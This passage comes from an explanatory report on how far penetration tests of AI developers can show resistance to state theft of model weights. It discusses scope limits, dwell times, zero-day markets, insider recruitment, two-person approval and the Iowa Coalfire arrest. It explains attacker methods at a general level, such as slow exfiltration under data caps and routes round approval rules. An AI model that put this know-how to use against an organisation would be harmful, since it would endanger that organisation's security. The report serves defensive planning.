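From the top row to the bottom, c more than doubles, but the board member's estimate after one clean test rises by only 2.5 percentage points. So a board can conclude that one ordinary test is weak evidence without first settling the argument about c. The argument matters more if the testers are very good. With d at 0.9, the estimate after one clean test would be 13.4% in the top row and 21.1% in the bottom row.

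Expert opinion won't settle w. RAND's experts broadly agreed about the digital methods, but their views varied widely on physical access, supply chains, human intelligence and the interception of data, the categories this contract covers least. They also agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk, which is a reason to doubt the 80% row.

Three other considerations lower c. First, real operations combine methods, so forbidding a single step can prevent testers from completing a whole route. If a route needed two different methods picked at random from the list, the chance that the contract exercised or simulated both would be 22%. (This estimate is crude, because methods that go together, such as stealing a password and then widening the access it gives, tend to be in scope together.) Second, setting aside a tenth of the probability for methods that RAND's experts don't know about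 would lower the plain count from 0.42 to 0.38. Third, if the company repairs every hole that the testers find, the remaining holes will increasingly lie outside the scope, so c should be lower for the same contract the following year.

### The case for limits

Clients still have good reason to set rules. A test without limits would involve crimes against people who had never agreed to it, and it could do real damage. Kumar warns in *Red Team Rules of Engagement*, a testing firm's guide, that without clear rules a team may chase the wrong objectives or knock critical systems offline. In *From Firewalls to Frontiers*, Sinha, Grimes and colleagues (2025) want the people who test AI models to adopt formal rules of engagement too, because such rules make testers and clients accountable to each other. The same paper observes that attackers "exploit the weakest link in a system". Even entirely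 justified rules can keep testers away from that link.

A subtler defence of a narrow scope is that it lets testers go deeper. Ten people who spend twelve weeks on one system will find things they would miss if they had to cover fifty. In the formula, the client gives up some c to get more d, and the weight of a clean result depends on their product.

Narrowing the scope to test more deeply is sometimes worthwhile. If a team spread across the whole company would have only a 10% chance of finding a route, and halving the scope would raise that to 40%, the product doubles. But d can't exceed 1, so a team that already has a 50% chance would have to be certain of finding a route to make up for losing half its scope, and it could not make up for losing more. The case for depth is stronger when the client mainly wants flaws to fix, because each flaw is then worth finding whatever the testers missed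 elsewhere.

Testers can simulate some of the attacks they aren't allowed to carry out. A company can't let them bribe an engineer, but it can give them an engineer's login and see how far they get. GitLab runs some operations this way, starting from access that a trusted insider provides. Such a test shows how well the company would contain a traitor, but not how hard it would be to recruit one.

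### Putting the exclusions in the report

The exclusions are usually easy to find in the rules of engagement, but the people who rely on the result may read only the report or a summary of it. In their template, Scarfone and colleagues suggest that a report include at least the weaknesses found and recommended fixes. A report on a clean test could meet that standard and barely mention what the testers were not allowed to try.

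The exclusions belong in the same paragraph as the result. An honest summary of the invented test would be "In twelve weeks, ten testers did not copy the dummy file. They could try 14 of RAND's 38 attack methods, received the results of four more, and could not try the other 20." The coverage table should follow, with any rule changes the two sides made during the test.

The report should also give the reason for each exclusion, a date and the name of whoever asked for it. Blackmail will still be illegal next year, but a cloud provider that refused testing might agree if a large enough customer pressed it. The board should worry if something was excluded because the operations team was busy. The date would help a company notice an exclusion whose reason has expired, like that of GitLab's laptops. The report should then point to any other evidence about the gap, such as the provider's own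 test results or a review of how the company screens its staff.

FedRAMP, the programme that approves cloud services for US federal agencies, offers a precedent for making clients justify what they leave out of a test. According to the testing firm Coalfire, FedRAMP reviewers have historically required applicants to defend leaving out any attack model.

A list of untested routes could help attackers, which is a fair reason not to publish the full table. Scarfone and colleagues advise keeping both the rules and the report under tight control. But the company can show the table to its board, insurers and regulator, and publish only the totals for each category. If even the totals are too sensitive to publish, it shouldn't publish the clean result either.

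## Time, money and unknown software flaws

The coverage table helps estimate c, but the strength of a clean result as evidence also depends on d, the chance that the testers find an in-scope route. A state can assign more people to the search, wait longer, and use software flaws that nobody else knows about, while testers can do only a little of each.

### Person-weeks

In the interview with Rodriguez and Harris, Nevo gave the extreme example of a client who has someone attack a system for 30 minutes and then feels safe from Russia for five years. Real tests are far longer, and CISA's took about three months. Most commercial contracts are private, but many are for smaller tests than CISA's. Suppose a small one employs four people for six weeks, for a total of 24 person-weeks.

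RAND's OC5 operation has 1,000 people working for "years". If that means two years, the total is 104,000 person-weeks, more than 4,000 times as much. The table shows the same comparison for the other classes, assuming RAND's "several months" for OC3 means half a year.

| Operation | People | Weeks | Person-weeks | Multiple of the small contract |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small contract | 4 | 6 | 24 | 1 |
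| The AI developer's invented test | 10 | 12 | 120 | 5 |
| OC3 | 10 | 26 | 260 | 11 |
| OC4 | 100 | 52 | 5,200 | 217 |
| OC5 | 1,000 | 104 | 104,000 | 4,333 |

RAND's upper budget of $1 billion, spread over 104,000 person-weeks, is about $9,600 per person-week. At that rate, the small contract would cost about $230,000.

The ratio does not make the state 4,000 times as likely to get in. If four testers already have a 90% chance of finding a careless mistake, extra labour can add at most 10 percentage points. Extra people matter much more when a weakness is very hard to find. Suppose a team working for six weeks has a one-in-a-thousand chance of finding an obscure flaw. If the state's operation amounted to 4,333 such teams, each with an independent chance, the probability that at least one found the flaw would be 1 − 0.999^4333, or about 99%.

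That calculation makes the state look stronger than it is. People in one operation share the same ideas and duplicate each other's work, and many of them never look for a way in. Volt Typhoon, a hacking group backed by the Chinese government, puts a lot of its labour into hiding its activity. *Researchers uncover Volt Typhoon's covert, ephemeral network* (Kapko, 2026) reported that since late 2023 the group has sent its traffic through chains of other people's hacked routers and office equipment. The group builds and dismantles these chains every day and can assemble a new one in less than two minutes. Michael Horka, who led the research at the telecoms company Lumen, called this "considerable effort devoted not even to get into their end targets".

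If only a tenth of the state's effort goes into a useful search, its chance of finding the obscure flaw falls from 99% to 35%, which is still about 350 times the testers' chance. After a company has fixed everything its testers reported, most of the remaining flaws are obscure ones.

### What a deadline removes

Besides having more people than a test team, a state can wait for the company to change. Even forty testers working for six weeks would see the company only as it was during that time.

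A state might wait for a mistake. Suppose that about once every two years an administrator leaves a copy of the weights on a poorly protected server, and a colleague notices within days and removes it. If these mistakes happen at random, the chance of at least one in t years is 1 − e^(−t/2), which is about 6% for a six-week test and 92% for five years. The state has to be watching before the copy is removed, so it has a good reason to keep a foothold in the network even when there is nothing worth stealing yet.

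A state might also wait for a new flaw in software that the company uses. *Google: Vulnerability disclosures double to 10,000 per month* (Greig, 2026) reports that researchers and companies disclosed 10,740 software flaws in August 2026, up from 5,045 in January. At August's rate, nearly 15,000 more would become public in the six weeks after a test ended. Hardly any of them would matter to a particular company, but one in its firewall could be enough to let an attacker in. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) gives an estimate from Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, that attackers in 2025 started using a flaw, on average, about a week before its maker released a fix.

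Staff changes also create openings for attackers. An engineer may leave without anyone cancelling their login, or a new administrator may not yet know which requests are normal. Testers will encounter these openings only if they occur during the contract.

The deadline also forces testers to hurry, which makes them more likely to set off alarms. Suppose the weights take up one terabyte and a team reaches them with a week left. The team would have to send out about 1.7 megabytes per second to copy the whole file in time. An intruder with a year could do it at 32 kilobytes per second, which is much easier to hide in a data centre's ordinary traffic. If the company has capped how fast data can leave, as RAND recommends, a cap that stops the testers may still let the slower intruder through.

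Testers' incentives make this worse. Nevo had heard organisations say that their red teams always get in but the defenders always notice. Nevo pointed out that clients often judge a team by how far it gets, so it has little reason to go slowly and stay hidden. Catching such a team is weak evidence that the organisation would catch a patient attacker.

A client can make up some of the lost time at fairly low cost by spreading the same labour over a longer period. Four testers who work one week a month for six months put in 24 person-weeks, the same as four who work six weeks straight. The team working monthly would see half a year of new flaws and staff changes, although it would still miss a mistake that someone made and corrected between visits.

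### How long state intruders stay

Security companies measure an intruder's patience by *dwell time*, the time from the break-in to its discovery. Kutscher gave a median of 14 days for the intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, up from 11 the year before. The median for espionage was 122 days. The overall figure is low partly because many criminals want a quick result and reveal themselves by demanding a ransom.

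*PRC State-Sponsored Actors Compromise and Maintain Persistent Access to U.S. Critical Infrastructure*, a 2024 warning from CISA, the National Security Agency and the FBI, reported signs that the Chinese state-sponsored group Volt Typhoon had kept access to some victims for at least five years. The group returned to the same organisations to keep its stolen logins current. At one of them, it probably copied the database of user accounts and scrambled passwords from three servers over four years. It may also have avoided using stolen logins outside working hours, when their use would have looked odd.

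One victim was a small public utility in Littleton, Massachusetts. SecurityWeek's *China's Volt Typhoon Hackers Dwelled in US Electric Grid for 300 Days* reports that the utility was already installing new monitoring for its industrial equipment when the intrusion was discovered.

The whole purpose of these operations was to maintain access. CISA and its partners concluded that Volt Typhoon wanted to be in position to disrupt American infrastructure in a crisis or war. A thief who wants model weights can leave as soon as they are copied, so five years is a poor guide to how long a theft would take.

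The BRICKSTORM campaign is a closer comparison, because its targets included technology companies and the intruders downloaded source code. BRICKSTORM is a back door, a hidden program that lets an intruder return at will. *Another BRICKSTORM* (Yoder, Wolfram and colleagues, 2025) links it to groups suspected of working for China and reports that the intruders went undetected for an average of 393 days. They preferred to install it on network appliances, which cannot run the usual monitoring software. One copy had a timer that kept it from making contact until a date months later. If testers on a six-week contract had planted that copy, they would have handed in their report before the timer ran out. Discovery would end an operation at GitLab, but these intruders installed that copy after the victim had begun investigating them.

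CISA's *BRICKSTORM Backdoor* (2025) describes an attack on one victim. On 11 April 2024 the intruders used a back door on a web server at the edge of the network and copied a database of accounts from another machine there. By the next day they had used a stolen login to reach the internal network. They kept their access until at least 3 September 2025, almost 17 months later.

| Period | Days |
|---|---|
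| Median dwell time, all Mandiant cases in 2025 | 14 |
| Small six-week contract | 42 |
| Minimum active testing under the European Central Bank's rules | 84 |
| Median dwell time, espionage cases in 2025 | 122 |
| Volt Typhoon at Littleton | more than 300 |
| Average dwell time, BRICKSTORM | 393 |
| CISA's BRICKSTORM victim | about 510 |
| Volt Typhoon's longest known footholds | more than 1,800 |

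Dwell time depends as much on the defenders as on the attackers, and the figures cannot include undiscovered intrusions. A long stay also doesn't show that the attackers needed the time. In the CISA case, the attackers moved from the web server into the internal network in two days, and a competent red team could have done the same within its contract. But a six-week test could not have shown whether the defenders would notice an intruder who then stayed for 17 months.

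Every extra week an attacker waits is also another chance to get caught. An intruder who runs a 2% risk of discovery each week has an 89% chance of lasting six weeks but only a 12% chance of lasting two years. That helps explain why Volt Typhoon works so hard to hide. But an intruder who stays hidden long enough outlasts the evidence of the break-in. In many BRICKSTORM cases, Yoder and colleagues could not work out how the intruders had got in, because the victims had already deleted the logs from that period. Kutscher warned that companies following the standard practice of keeping logs for 90 days cannot see the start of intrusions like these. An AI developer that keeps its logs for 90 days has little basis for saying that nobody broke in last year.

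### Flaws that nobody else knows about

Charrier, Sadowski and colleagues (2026), in *Look What You Made Us Patch*, counted 90 zero-days in 2025, meaning flaws that attackers exploited before a public fix existed. There were 78 in 2024 and a record 100 in 2023. They attributed at least 10 of the 2025 flaws to Chinese espionage groups and nine to financially motivated criminals. For the first time, they attributed more to companies that sell surveillance tools than to traditional state espionage groups, so a government no longer needs its own researchers to find the zero-days it uses.

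The count of ten a year includes only flaws that somebody caught in use and disclosed. Charrier and colleagues suspected that their figure of 14 for edge devices was too low, because defenders have trouble seeing what happens on them. Edge devices are machines, such as firewalls, that sit between a company's network and the internet. Just over half of the zero-day attacks that Charrier and colleagues attributed to state espionage groups went through edge devices and security products. One flaw can also give attackers access to many systems. Kapko reported confirmed zero-day campaigns by Volt Typhoon against four products that companies use to manage their networks and computers.

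States have ways of acquiring zero-days that no testing firm has. Nevo described Chinese regulations that require researchers and organisations with any presence in the country to report the flaws they find to the government, which passes them to its own hackers. A capable attacker can also break into the systems through which researchers report flaws to software makers, and read each new report as it arrives. Charrier and colleagues suggested that the intruders in the BRICKSTORM campaign may have stolen technology companies' source code and development documents to look for new flaws in their products.

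Anyone else can try to buy an unknown flaw. Crowdfense, a broker that buys flaws to resell to governments, published a price list in 2024 offering $5 million to $7 million for a way into an iPhone and up to $5 million for Android phones. Phones are among the most expensive targets, and a flaw in office equipment would normally cost much less. Even the lowest iPhone offer is more than 20 times the price of the small contract, but the highest is less than 1% of an OC5 budget.

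A state can also keep its purchases for a long time. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (2017), a RAND study by Lillian Ablon and Andy Bogart, examined more than 200 zero-day exploits (working attacks on unknown flaws) dating from 2002 to 2016. On average, an exploit and its underlying flaw stayed secret for 6.9 years after the initial discovery. A quarter lasted less than about a year and a half, and another quarter lasted more than nine and a half years. The study estimated that outsiders would independently find about 5.7% of a stockpile within a year. At that rate, they would find about 11% of a state's stockpile during a two-year operation.

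These figures are old, and they came from a single private group of researchers whose collection of flaws may not have been typical even then. Disclosures doubled in the first eight months of 2026 as AI sped up the search for flaws, so flaws may well stay secret for less time today.

Testers rarely use a zero-day on a client, partly because of the price. Once they have used it, they also ought to tell the client and the software's maker, who will fix it. If they keep quiet to reuse it on the next client, they leave the first one exposed to anyone else who finds the flaw. A spy has no such duty and can spread the cost over many victims. A $1 million flaw used against 50 organisations costs $20,000 for each. The client would also learn little for the money. It already knows that an unknown flaw in its firewall would let someone through, and it can find out what would happen next by giving the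 testers a foothold behind it.

Testers sometimes discover new flaws during a contract, particularly in software the client wrote. Their chances may be better than usual at an AI company. Nevo said in 2024 that the software and hardware used for machine learning were "shockingly insecure", and that some of its makers warned in their documentation against using it where security mattered. Ablon and Bogart found that developing a working exploit took a median of 22 days once a researcher had found the flaw. An exploit that took that long would fit into a six-week test only if the team found the flaw in the first half.

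### Known flaws and stolen passwords

A defender of the test can reply that secret flaws are irrelevant because states mostly break in the same way as other attackers, and there is good evidence that they do. CISA reported that Volt Typhoon often uses publicly available attack code for known flaws, although it is also adept at finding new ones. Once inside, the group rarely uses malicious software. It logs in with stolen accounts and uses the administrative tools already on the machines. At Littleton it came in through a firewall flaw that had been known for a year, according to MITRE's summary of a *Dark Reading* article. The BRICKSTORM intruders also used stolen logins to move around.

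Google's researchers found the same pattern on a larger scale. Attackers had exploited 141 of the flaws disclosed in the first eight months of 2026, compared with 127 for all of 2025. Greig reported that the researchers attributed the rise to attackers quickly turning dangerous known flaws into weapons, "rather than a flood of new zero-days".

A red team can also look for unpatched firewalls, steal passwords and misuse administrative tools, and it may do so as well as the state's own staff. If states usually get in this way, both c and d should be higher than in the earlier examples. Suppose that 70% of vulnerable companies would fall to ordinary methods that the contract allows, and that a good team finds such a weakness 90% of the time. Then c is 0.7, d is 0.9 and the likelihood ratio is 2.7. The board member who started at 10% should rise to 23%, compared with 12.2% in the first example.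 This supports spending money on a good team, but the company is still more than three times as likely to be vulnerable as resistant.

The 70% is probably too generous for a well-defended AI developer. States have little reason to use a valuable secret flaw on a victim that has left an old one unpatched, and CISA noted that some of Volt Typhoon's victims were small organisations with limited security. If a company has patched its old flaws, a state that wants the weights badly enough will use a secret one. In the example, ordinary methods would not have broken into 81% of the vulnerable companies that pass the test.

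Known cases probably also overrepresent ordinary methods, because these leave traces that defenders know how to recognise. In other cases, nobody knows what the attackers used. Yoder and colleagues confirmed that attackers used a zero-day to get into at least one BRICKSTORM victim, but could not establish how they entered many of the rest. CISA also could not say how intruders first reached the victim's web server in the case it examined.

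If only 40% of vulnerable companies would fall to ordinary methods, surviving a test by the same excellent team would raise the board member's estimate to 15%. That estimate also covers only the flaws known and the passwords in use during the test, and both will have changed within months.

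## Recruiting and coercing insiders

A state that has no secret flaw or stolen password to use can look for an insider, someone with legitimate access who helps an attacker willingly, under pressure or unknowingly. Testing contracts usually forbid recruiting insiders, so passing a test is very little evidence that an organization is secure against this kind of attack.

### How states get help from inside

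The most familiar way to recruit an insider is with money. In 2014 and 2015, Saudi officials cultivated two Twitter employees, neither of whom had to hack anything to reach user data. Ahmad Abouammo, who managed media partnerships in the Middle East, received a luxury watch and about $300,000, and looked up private details of a prominent critic of the Saudi royal family. In August 2022, a jury convicted him of acting as an unregistered Saudi agent, and a judge later sentenced him to three and a half years in prison. The other employee, Ali Alzabarah, helped keep the site running. According to American prosecutors, he viewed data from more than 6,000 accounts in 2015, although his job didn't require it. Managers confronted him that December. He flew to Saudi Arabia the next day and has not stood trial.

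Some insiders work for a cause. Ana Montes, a senior analyst at the US Defense Intelligence Agency, spied for Cuba for about 16 years because she opposed American policy in Latin America. She memorised documents at the office and typed them up at home, so monitoring outgoing files would not have caught her. An insider could steal a research idea the same way, though not a terabyte of model weights.

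States can also pressure insiders through their relatives. Uyghurs abroad have told Amnesty International that Chinese officials pressed them for information by targeting their family members in China. An engineer with parents in a country that does this may be vulnerable even without debts or grievances.

A state can also get its own candidate hired. North Korea has sent thousands of IT workers into remote jobs under false or stolen identities, mainly to earn money for the government. Christina Chapman, an American, helped them get jobs at more than 300 US companies and kept their company laptops running at her home in Arizona. A judge sentenced her to eight and a half years in prison in July 2025. Some of the workers also steal data. American prosecutors said in 2025 that people in one scheme had accessed export-controlled files at a Californian defence contractor that develops AI-powered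 equipment. In July 2024 the security company KnowBe4 admitted that it had hired a North Korean after four video interviews and a background check. Its staff caught him only because his company laptop began loading malicious software as soon as it arrived.

Other employees don't realise whom they are helping. Xu Yanjun, a Chinese intelligence officer, courted an engineer at GE Aviation using a false name and a science association as cover. The engineer had accepted a paid invitation to lecture in Nanjing in 2017, and the requests became more specific after the lecture. By then the FBI was working with the engineer, and Xu later received a 20-year sentence.

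An insider can get an attack into a network with no internet connection. The best-known example is Natanz, the Iranian uranium plant that the Stuxnet malware sabotaged. Kim Zetter and Huib Modderkolk reported for Yahoo News in 2019 that Dutch intelligence, at the request of the CIA and Israel's Mossad, had recruited an Iranian engineer who got Stuxnet into the plant in 2007. In 2024 Modderkolk gave a different account in the Dutch newspaper *de Volkskrant*, naming a Dutch engineer based in Dubai. No government has confirmed either version. Later versions of Stuxnet seem to have arrived through Iranian contractors who didn't know their computers were infected. Outside analysts estimate that the sabotage destroyed about 1,000 centrifuges.

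### An insider whom no state recruited

An insider's theft does not by itself show that a state recruited them. According to the US Department of Justice's *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty of Economic Espionage*, the software engineer Linwei Ding copied more than 2,000 confidential pages to a personal cloud account between about May 2022 and April 2023. The pages described the chips and software that Google uses to train large AI models, not the models' weights. During that time, Ding was also discussing a senior job at one Chinese technology company and founding another.

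In January 2026 a jury convicted Ding of seven counts of trade-secret theft and seven of economic espionage. But in August the judge threw out the espionage convictions for lack of evidence that Ding intended or knew that the theft would benefit China's government (Reuters, *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned*, 2026). Ding was sentenced to a year in prison minus a day (Miller, *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*, 2026) and is appealing the remaining convictions (MLex, *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*).

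The case shows how much one employee could take, though it is not evidence of state recruitment. The judge called the theft "ad hoc, disorganized and feeble", according to Law360's *Ex-Google Engineer Wins Partial Acquittal After IP Theft Trial*, yet it went on for about eleven months. An employee with a professional handler would presumably be more effective.

### Why testers cannot do the same

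Besides sending deceptive emails, testers make pretext calls, such as phoning a help desk and pretending to be a locked-out employee. These methods measure whether staff make mistakes and whether the company's technology limits the damage. A recruited employee acts deliberately, so anti-phishing training doesn't help. They know which actions are normal for their job, can wait for a good moment, and can give a colleague a plausible explanation if something looks odd.

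The European Central Bank wants contracts for red-team tests of banks to forbid blackmail and "threatening or bribing employees", and it applies the same rule to a bank's in-house testers. A bank can therefore pass the most formal kind of red-team test without anyone having tried to bribe or threaten its staff.

The ban is sensible because recruitment is nearly impossible to test honestly. Employees who consent to the test know the bribe is fake, so their answers mean little. Testing employees without their consent means experimenting on their loyalty, perhaps by using their debts or marriages. As with home networks, the employer can't consent for them.

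The company would also have to decide what to do with anyone who said yes. Firing them might be unlawful because the company created the temptation, and keeping them in the same job would be awkward. In some countries, privacy law or an agreement with staff representatives would forbid the operation.

Threats are a worse problem for testers, because a realistic test has to frighten the engineer, which is itself the harm, and a better contract can't change that. If a tester threatens to have an engineer's mother arrested, the engineer's fear is real until someone reveals the trick, and making the threat may well be a crime. If the engineer knows about the trick beforehand, they won't be afraid, so the test can't measure how they would respond to a real threat.

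### What the substitutes measure

Simulated attacks usually have a volunteer play the traitor, which tests how well the company can contain an insider but not whether a state could recruit one. Often the volunteer just hands over a login, but the test is better if they attempt the theft themselves, using what they know about the company.

An access audit lists everyone who could copy the weights, alone or with help. The list must include suppliers and the cloud provider's staff. The audit measures how many people would be worth recruiting, and it can be nearly complete because a company can list its accounts and keyholders.

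The test that comes closest to real recruitment is a planted offer. The company invents a consultancy that offers employees paid interviews about their field, then counts how many employees report the offer. This approach is realistic. MI5, Britain's domestic security service, said in 2021 that fake profiles linked to hostile states had approached at least 10,000 British people over five years. To limit the harm, the company can announce in advance that it runs such tests, keep the results anonymous and end each test before anybody accepts money.

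Reporting matters because a state risks exposure with every approach. Suppose each person approached accepts with probability a, reports the approach with probability r, and otherwise quietly declines. If the state keeps trying until someone accepts or reports, the chance that it gets a recruit first is

a / (a + r)

Suppose a state approaches employees one at a time, and 1% accept while 30% report the approach. The chance that someone accepts before anyone reports is about 3%. If the state picks its targets well enough that 5% accept, and only 10% report, the chance is 33%. An organization can plant fake offers to estimate how often employees report a harmless-looking first contact. The reporting rate is probably lower for a threat against a relative, since reporting it might seem to put the relative in danger.

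### AI developers in 2026

AI developers now treat state recruitment of insiders as a practical problem. Constantin (2026), in *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage*, relays a *Financial Times* report that OpenAI has hired from the CIA and that Anthropic has hired from US intelligence for "internal risk" roles, which involve watching its own staff. Anthropic also told investors that job applicants using false identities had targeted it, and that state-backed actors could put pressure on employees. The intelligence hires may well help, but no published test shows how well they work. Anthropic's 2025 security standard excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats it was meant to stop.

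A case at OpenAI shows how hard it is to judge an insider's motives from outside. According to the US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026), staff found a recorder behind a television in an executive conference room on 30 September. On 9 October, the FBI arrested an engineer who had worked at OpenAI since July 2025 and had no authority to enter the room. ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026) reports that the room had no camera when someone planted the device. OpenAI then installed one, and the FBI says it filmed the engineer checking behind the television. The company saw no sign that the engineer had improperly accessed model weights.

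The engineer has pleaded not guilty to one count of intercepting conversations and faces trial on 20 January 2027, according to Constantin's *Ex-OpenAI engineer in bugging case faces January trial* (2026). There is no espionage charge, but prosecutors have pointed to contacts with Saudi officials and say that a Saudi military officer booked flights for the engineer's family. The defence replies that the officer is a relative by marriage, according to the Chinese news report *OpenAI会议室窃听案* (凤凰网, 2026). "There is no spy story that we’re talking about right now," the magistrate judge said when granting bail in November, as quoted in The Jerusalem Post's *Saudi ex-OpenAI engineer granted bail in alleged spying case*. Prosecutors have since asked the court to return the engineer to custody, according to KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy*. No public evidence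 so far establishes that a state directed the recording.

A recorder hidden in a meeting room collects conversations, not model weights, no matter who planted it. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warn that a brief conversation or a glimpse of a screen can give away some research insights. A red team trying to steal a dummy weights file would not test whether insights can leak in these ways.

### Two-person approval

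A company might reply that recruitment doesn't matter if copying the weights takes two people. Under two-person approval, one employee requests a sensitive action and another has to authorise it. This stops a lone recruit, or an outsider with one stolen login, from using the normal export process.

An example with invented numbers illustrates how much requiring a colleague's approval helps. Suppose 50 employees can request or approve a copy, and the state has an independent 1% chance of recruiting each of them. Suppose also that an honest colleague approves a plausible false request one time in five. Finally, suppose three administrators can bypass the rule, and each has the same 1% chance of being recruited.

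| Ways the state can succeed | Chance of success |
|---|---|
| No approval rule: any one of the 50 | 39% |
| Approval rule: two recruits among the 50 | 9% |
| The same, or one recruit and a careless approver | 15% |
| The same, or one recruited administrator | 18% |

The rule is well worth having because it cuts the risk by more than half, even with its weaknesses. But 18% is still a substantial risk, and the recruits may not be independent. A first recruit can tell the state which colleague is short of money, or recommend a friend for a vacancy.

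Careless approval is a realistic worry because colleagues do each other favours. In the Ding case, prosecutors alleged that another Google employee had scanned Ding's badge at an office entrance, making Ding appear to be at work while he was in China. A company can test this weakness realistically by having a volunteer submit false requests and counting the approvals.

Administrators are harder to guard against because someone has to maintain the approval software, its accounts and the servers that hold the weights. An administrator who can create a second account may be able to approve their own request. Edward Snowden, who took a huge number of secret files from the US National Security Agency in 2013, was a systems administrator, and the agency responded by announcing a two-person rule for administrators. The access audit should therefore look for the smallest group of people who could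 copy the weights by any path, including by changing the approval rule, because two-person approval is ineffective if one person can bypass it.

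## Physical and close-access testing and its legal hazards

A state that cannot recruit an employee can still send its own people to try to get inside the building or stay nearby with radio equipment. Both are forms of close access, meaning operations that need a person or device physically near the target. Testers can imitate a break-in fairly well, although they risk arrest even with a signed contract. They find it harder to imitate a radio operation, because the equipment also reaches neighbours who never agreed to a test.

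### From permission to exit

ISACA's *Physical Penetration Testing* defines a physical penetration test as a simulated attack on premises such as a building, data centre or server room. An AI developer might commission one to learn whether a stranger could reach the machines that hold its model weights.

Testers first need permission from everyone with rights over the building. *Physical Security Assessment Documentation*, from the testing firm TrustedSec, advises checking that the client owns the site. If others share it, the building's owner should sign too. A tenant can authorise a test of its own rooms, according to the security company CodeAnt AI, but usually not of the lobby, lifts or the building's badge readers. A burglar might have to get past all of these to reach the tenant's door.

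Leased data centres are harder to test. One company may own the building, another may run it and employ the guards, and a dozen customers may keep servers there in locked cages. A developer can authorise testers to open its own cage, but not to deceive the operator's guards or walk among other customers' machines. If the operator refuses, the test leaves out every door between the street and the cage, and the developer has to rely on whatever the operator will reveal about its own tests.

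Testers then get a letter of authorisation, known in the trade as a "get out of jail free" card, to show a guard or police officer what they are doing and whom to call. In *Unauthorised Access*, Allsopp (2009) says that if testers can take only one item, it should be this letter, signed by at least one senior company officer and preferably two. TrustedSec also wants a notary to confirm who signed, and warns that managers in IT or security may lack the authority to permit a break-in.

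According to the testing firm Triaxiom Security, the client gives the testers instructions about alarms as well as the usual targets and exclusions. During reconnaissance, the testers watch which doors staff use, when guards change shift and whether people hold doors open for strangers. To get in, they may follow an employee, pose as a contractor or defeat a badly fitted lock. To prove they were inside, they take a photograph, leave a business card on a desk or plug a harmless device into a machine.

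*Towards a Social Engineering Test Framework* cites a survey of testing methods that counts escape from the site as a separate phase. Escape deserves testing too, because a thief who has removed a disk still has to carry it past the guards.

### The Coalfire case

The best-known failure of an authorisation letter happened in Iowa. The Iowa Judicial Branch, which runs the state's courts, hired the security firm Coalfire in 2015 for tests that included entering buildings. Court officials later told the state senate that the 2015 testers had worked during business hours, had not broken into anything and had stayed in areas the courts controlled, according to the Iowa Legislative Services Agency's *Senate Committee on Government Oversight Meeting* (2019).

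The courts hired Coalfire again in 2019. The contract was worth $75,000, according to SecureWorld (2019). Coalfire drafted it from the 2015 papers, and the courts' lawyers did not review it. It covered several buildings, including the Dallas County Courthouse in Adel.

The two testers, Gary DeMercurio and Justin Wynn, later gave a minute-by-minute account in a lawsuit filing, *Plaintiffs' Statement of Facts in Resistance to Motion for Summary Judgment* (DeMercurio and Wynn, 2026). It is one side's version, but much of it quotes police body-camera video. They say the client specifically did not want local police to know about the test in advance. They had already got into the courts' headquarters in Des Moines and left a business card, and on the morning of 10 September a court employee congratulated them.

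That night they went to Adel. They found a courthouse door unlocked, let it lock behind them and opened it again from outside with a piece of plastic (Goodin, 2019, *How a turf war and a botched contract landed 2 pentesters*). They set off the alarm and waited to see how the police would respond.

The first officer arrived at about 12:31 a.m. Ten minutes later the two men came downstairs with their hands raised and handed over the letter. A sergeant phoned one of the court officials who had signed it, and the official confirmed the job. At 12:54 a deputy told the men they were free to go. They stayed to swap stories with the officers.

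Sheriff Chad Leonard arrived two minutes later and told the testers that "this isn't the Court's property, it's the County's property". Within about a minute he had decided to jail them. They spent roughly 20 hours in custody, accused of third-degree burglary, which is a felony, and possession of burglary tools. A magistrate raised their bail from $5,000 to $50,000 each, and later said nobody had mentioned that the courts had hired them.

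The client did little to help. Its first public statement said it "did not intend, or anticipate" a forced entry. In late October the county attorney reduced the charges to trespass, and the case was dismissed in January 2020.

The two men then sued the county and the sheriff, Chad Leonard. Their lawyer announced that the defendants had agreed on 21 January 2026 to pay $600,000, more than six years after the arrest (Diaz, 2026, *Settlement in DeMercurio and Wynn v. Dallas County and Chad Leonard*). The settlement ended the suit without a ruling on who could authorise the test. Leonard had kept insisting that the testers broke the law even after the charges were dropped (Reason, 2026, *Brickbat*).

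### Which ambiguity caused the arrest

The papers were unclear about hours, methods and authority over the building.

One clause set the hours at 6 a.m. to 6 p.m. Mountain time (Iowa is in the Central time zone), but another said physical tests "can be during the day and evening". The rules allowed lockpicking, but a separate authorisation form listed "force-open doors" among the forbidden tasks. People could disagree about whether opening a latch with a piece of plastic counted as force.

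The more basic problem was who had authority over the building. The state courts used it, but the county treated it as county property and had offices there unrelated to the courts. The sheriff was responsible for guarding it.

The dispute over authority explains the arrest. In the video, the sheriff talked about whose property it was, and the sergeant later agreed under oath that this was the sheriff's whole argument that night. Clearer clauses on hours and locks would not have helped, because the same court officials would have signed them.

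The other ambiguities caused problems afterwards by letting the courts say they had never expected a midnight break-in. Mark Rasch, who created the US Justice Department's computer crime unit, was unimpressed by that defence. He pointed out in Security Current that the rules named the courthouses and expressly permitted lockpicking.

An outside law firm investigated for the courts and found that they appeared to have authority over security in their own areas of county courthouses, such as courtrooms and judges' chambers, but that their authority over the rest was unclear (Associated Press, 2019). The firm thought the greatest problem was that nobody had considered the effect on the counties. The courts had told Coalfire in 2015 that they did not control the courthouses, but they may not have repeated this in 2019.

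CodeAnt AI advises informing the police before testing any building they protect. The courts had a reason not to, since officers who expect a test don't respond normally. But the courts could have told only the sheriff, much as only a small control team knows about a test at a bank. That would probably have prevented the arrest, and the deputies would still have responded normally.

### Other hazards

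A burglary charge usually requires intent to commit another crime inside, such as theft, and a testing contract helps disprove that intent. Trespass can require much less, so a tester with an honest purpose may still be guilty of it if the person who signed the authorization letter had no authority to permit entry.

Wi-Fi tests are legally risky because radio signals cross property lines and US federal law restricts the interception of other people's communications. In 2013 a federal appeals court let a wiretapping suit proceed against Google, whose Street View cars had collected data from unencrypted home networks. A tester who records all Wi-Fi traffic in range outside an office tower could likewise capture data from tenants who aren't part of the test.

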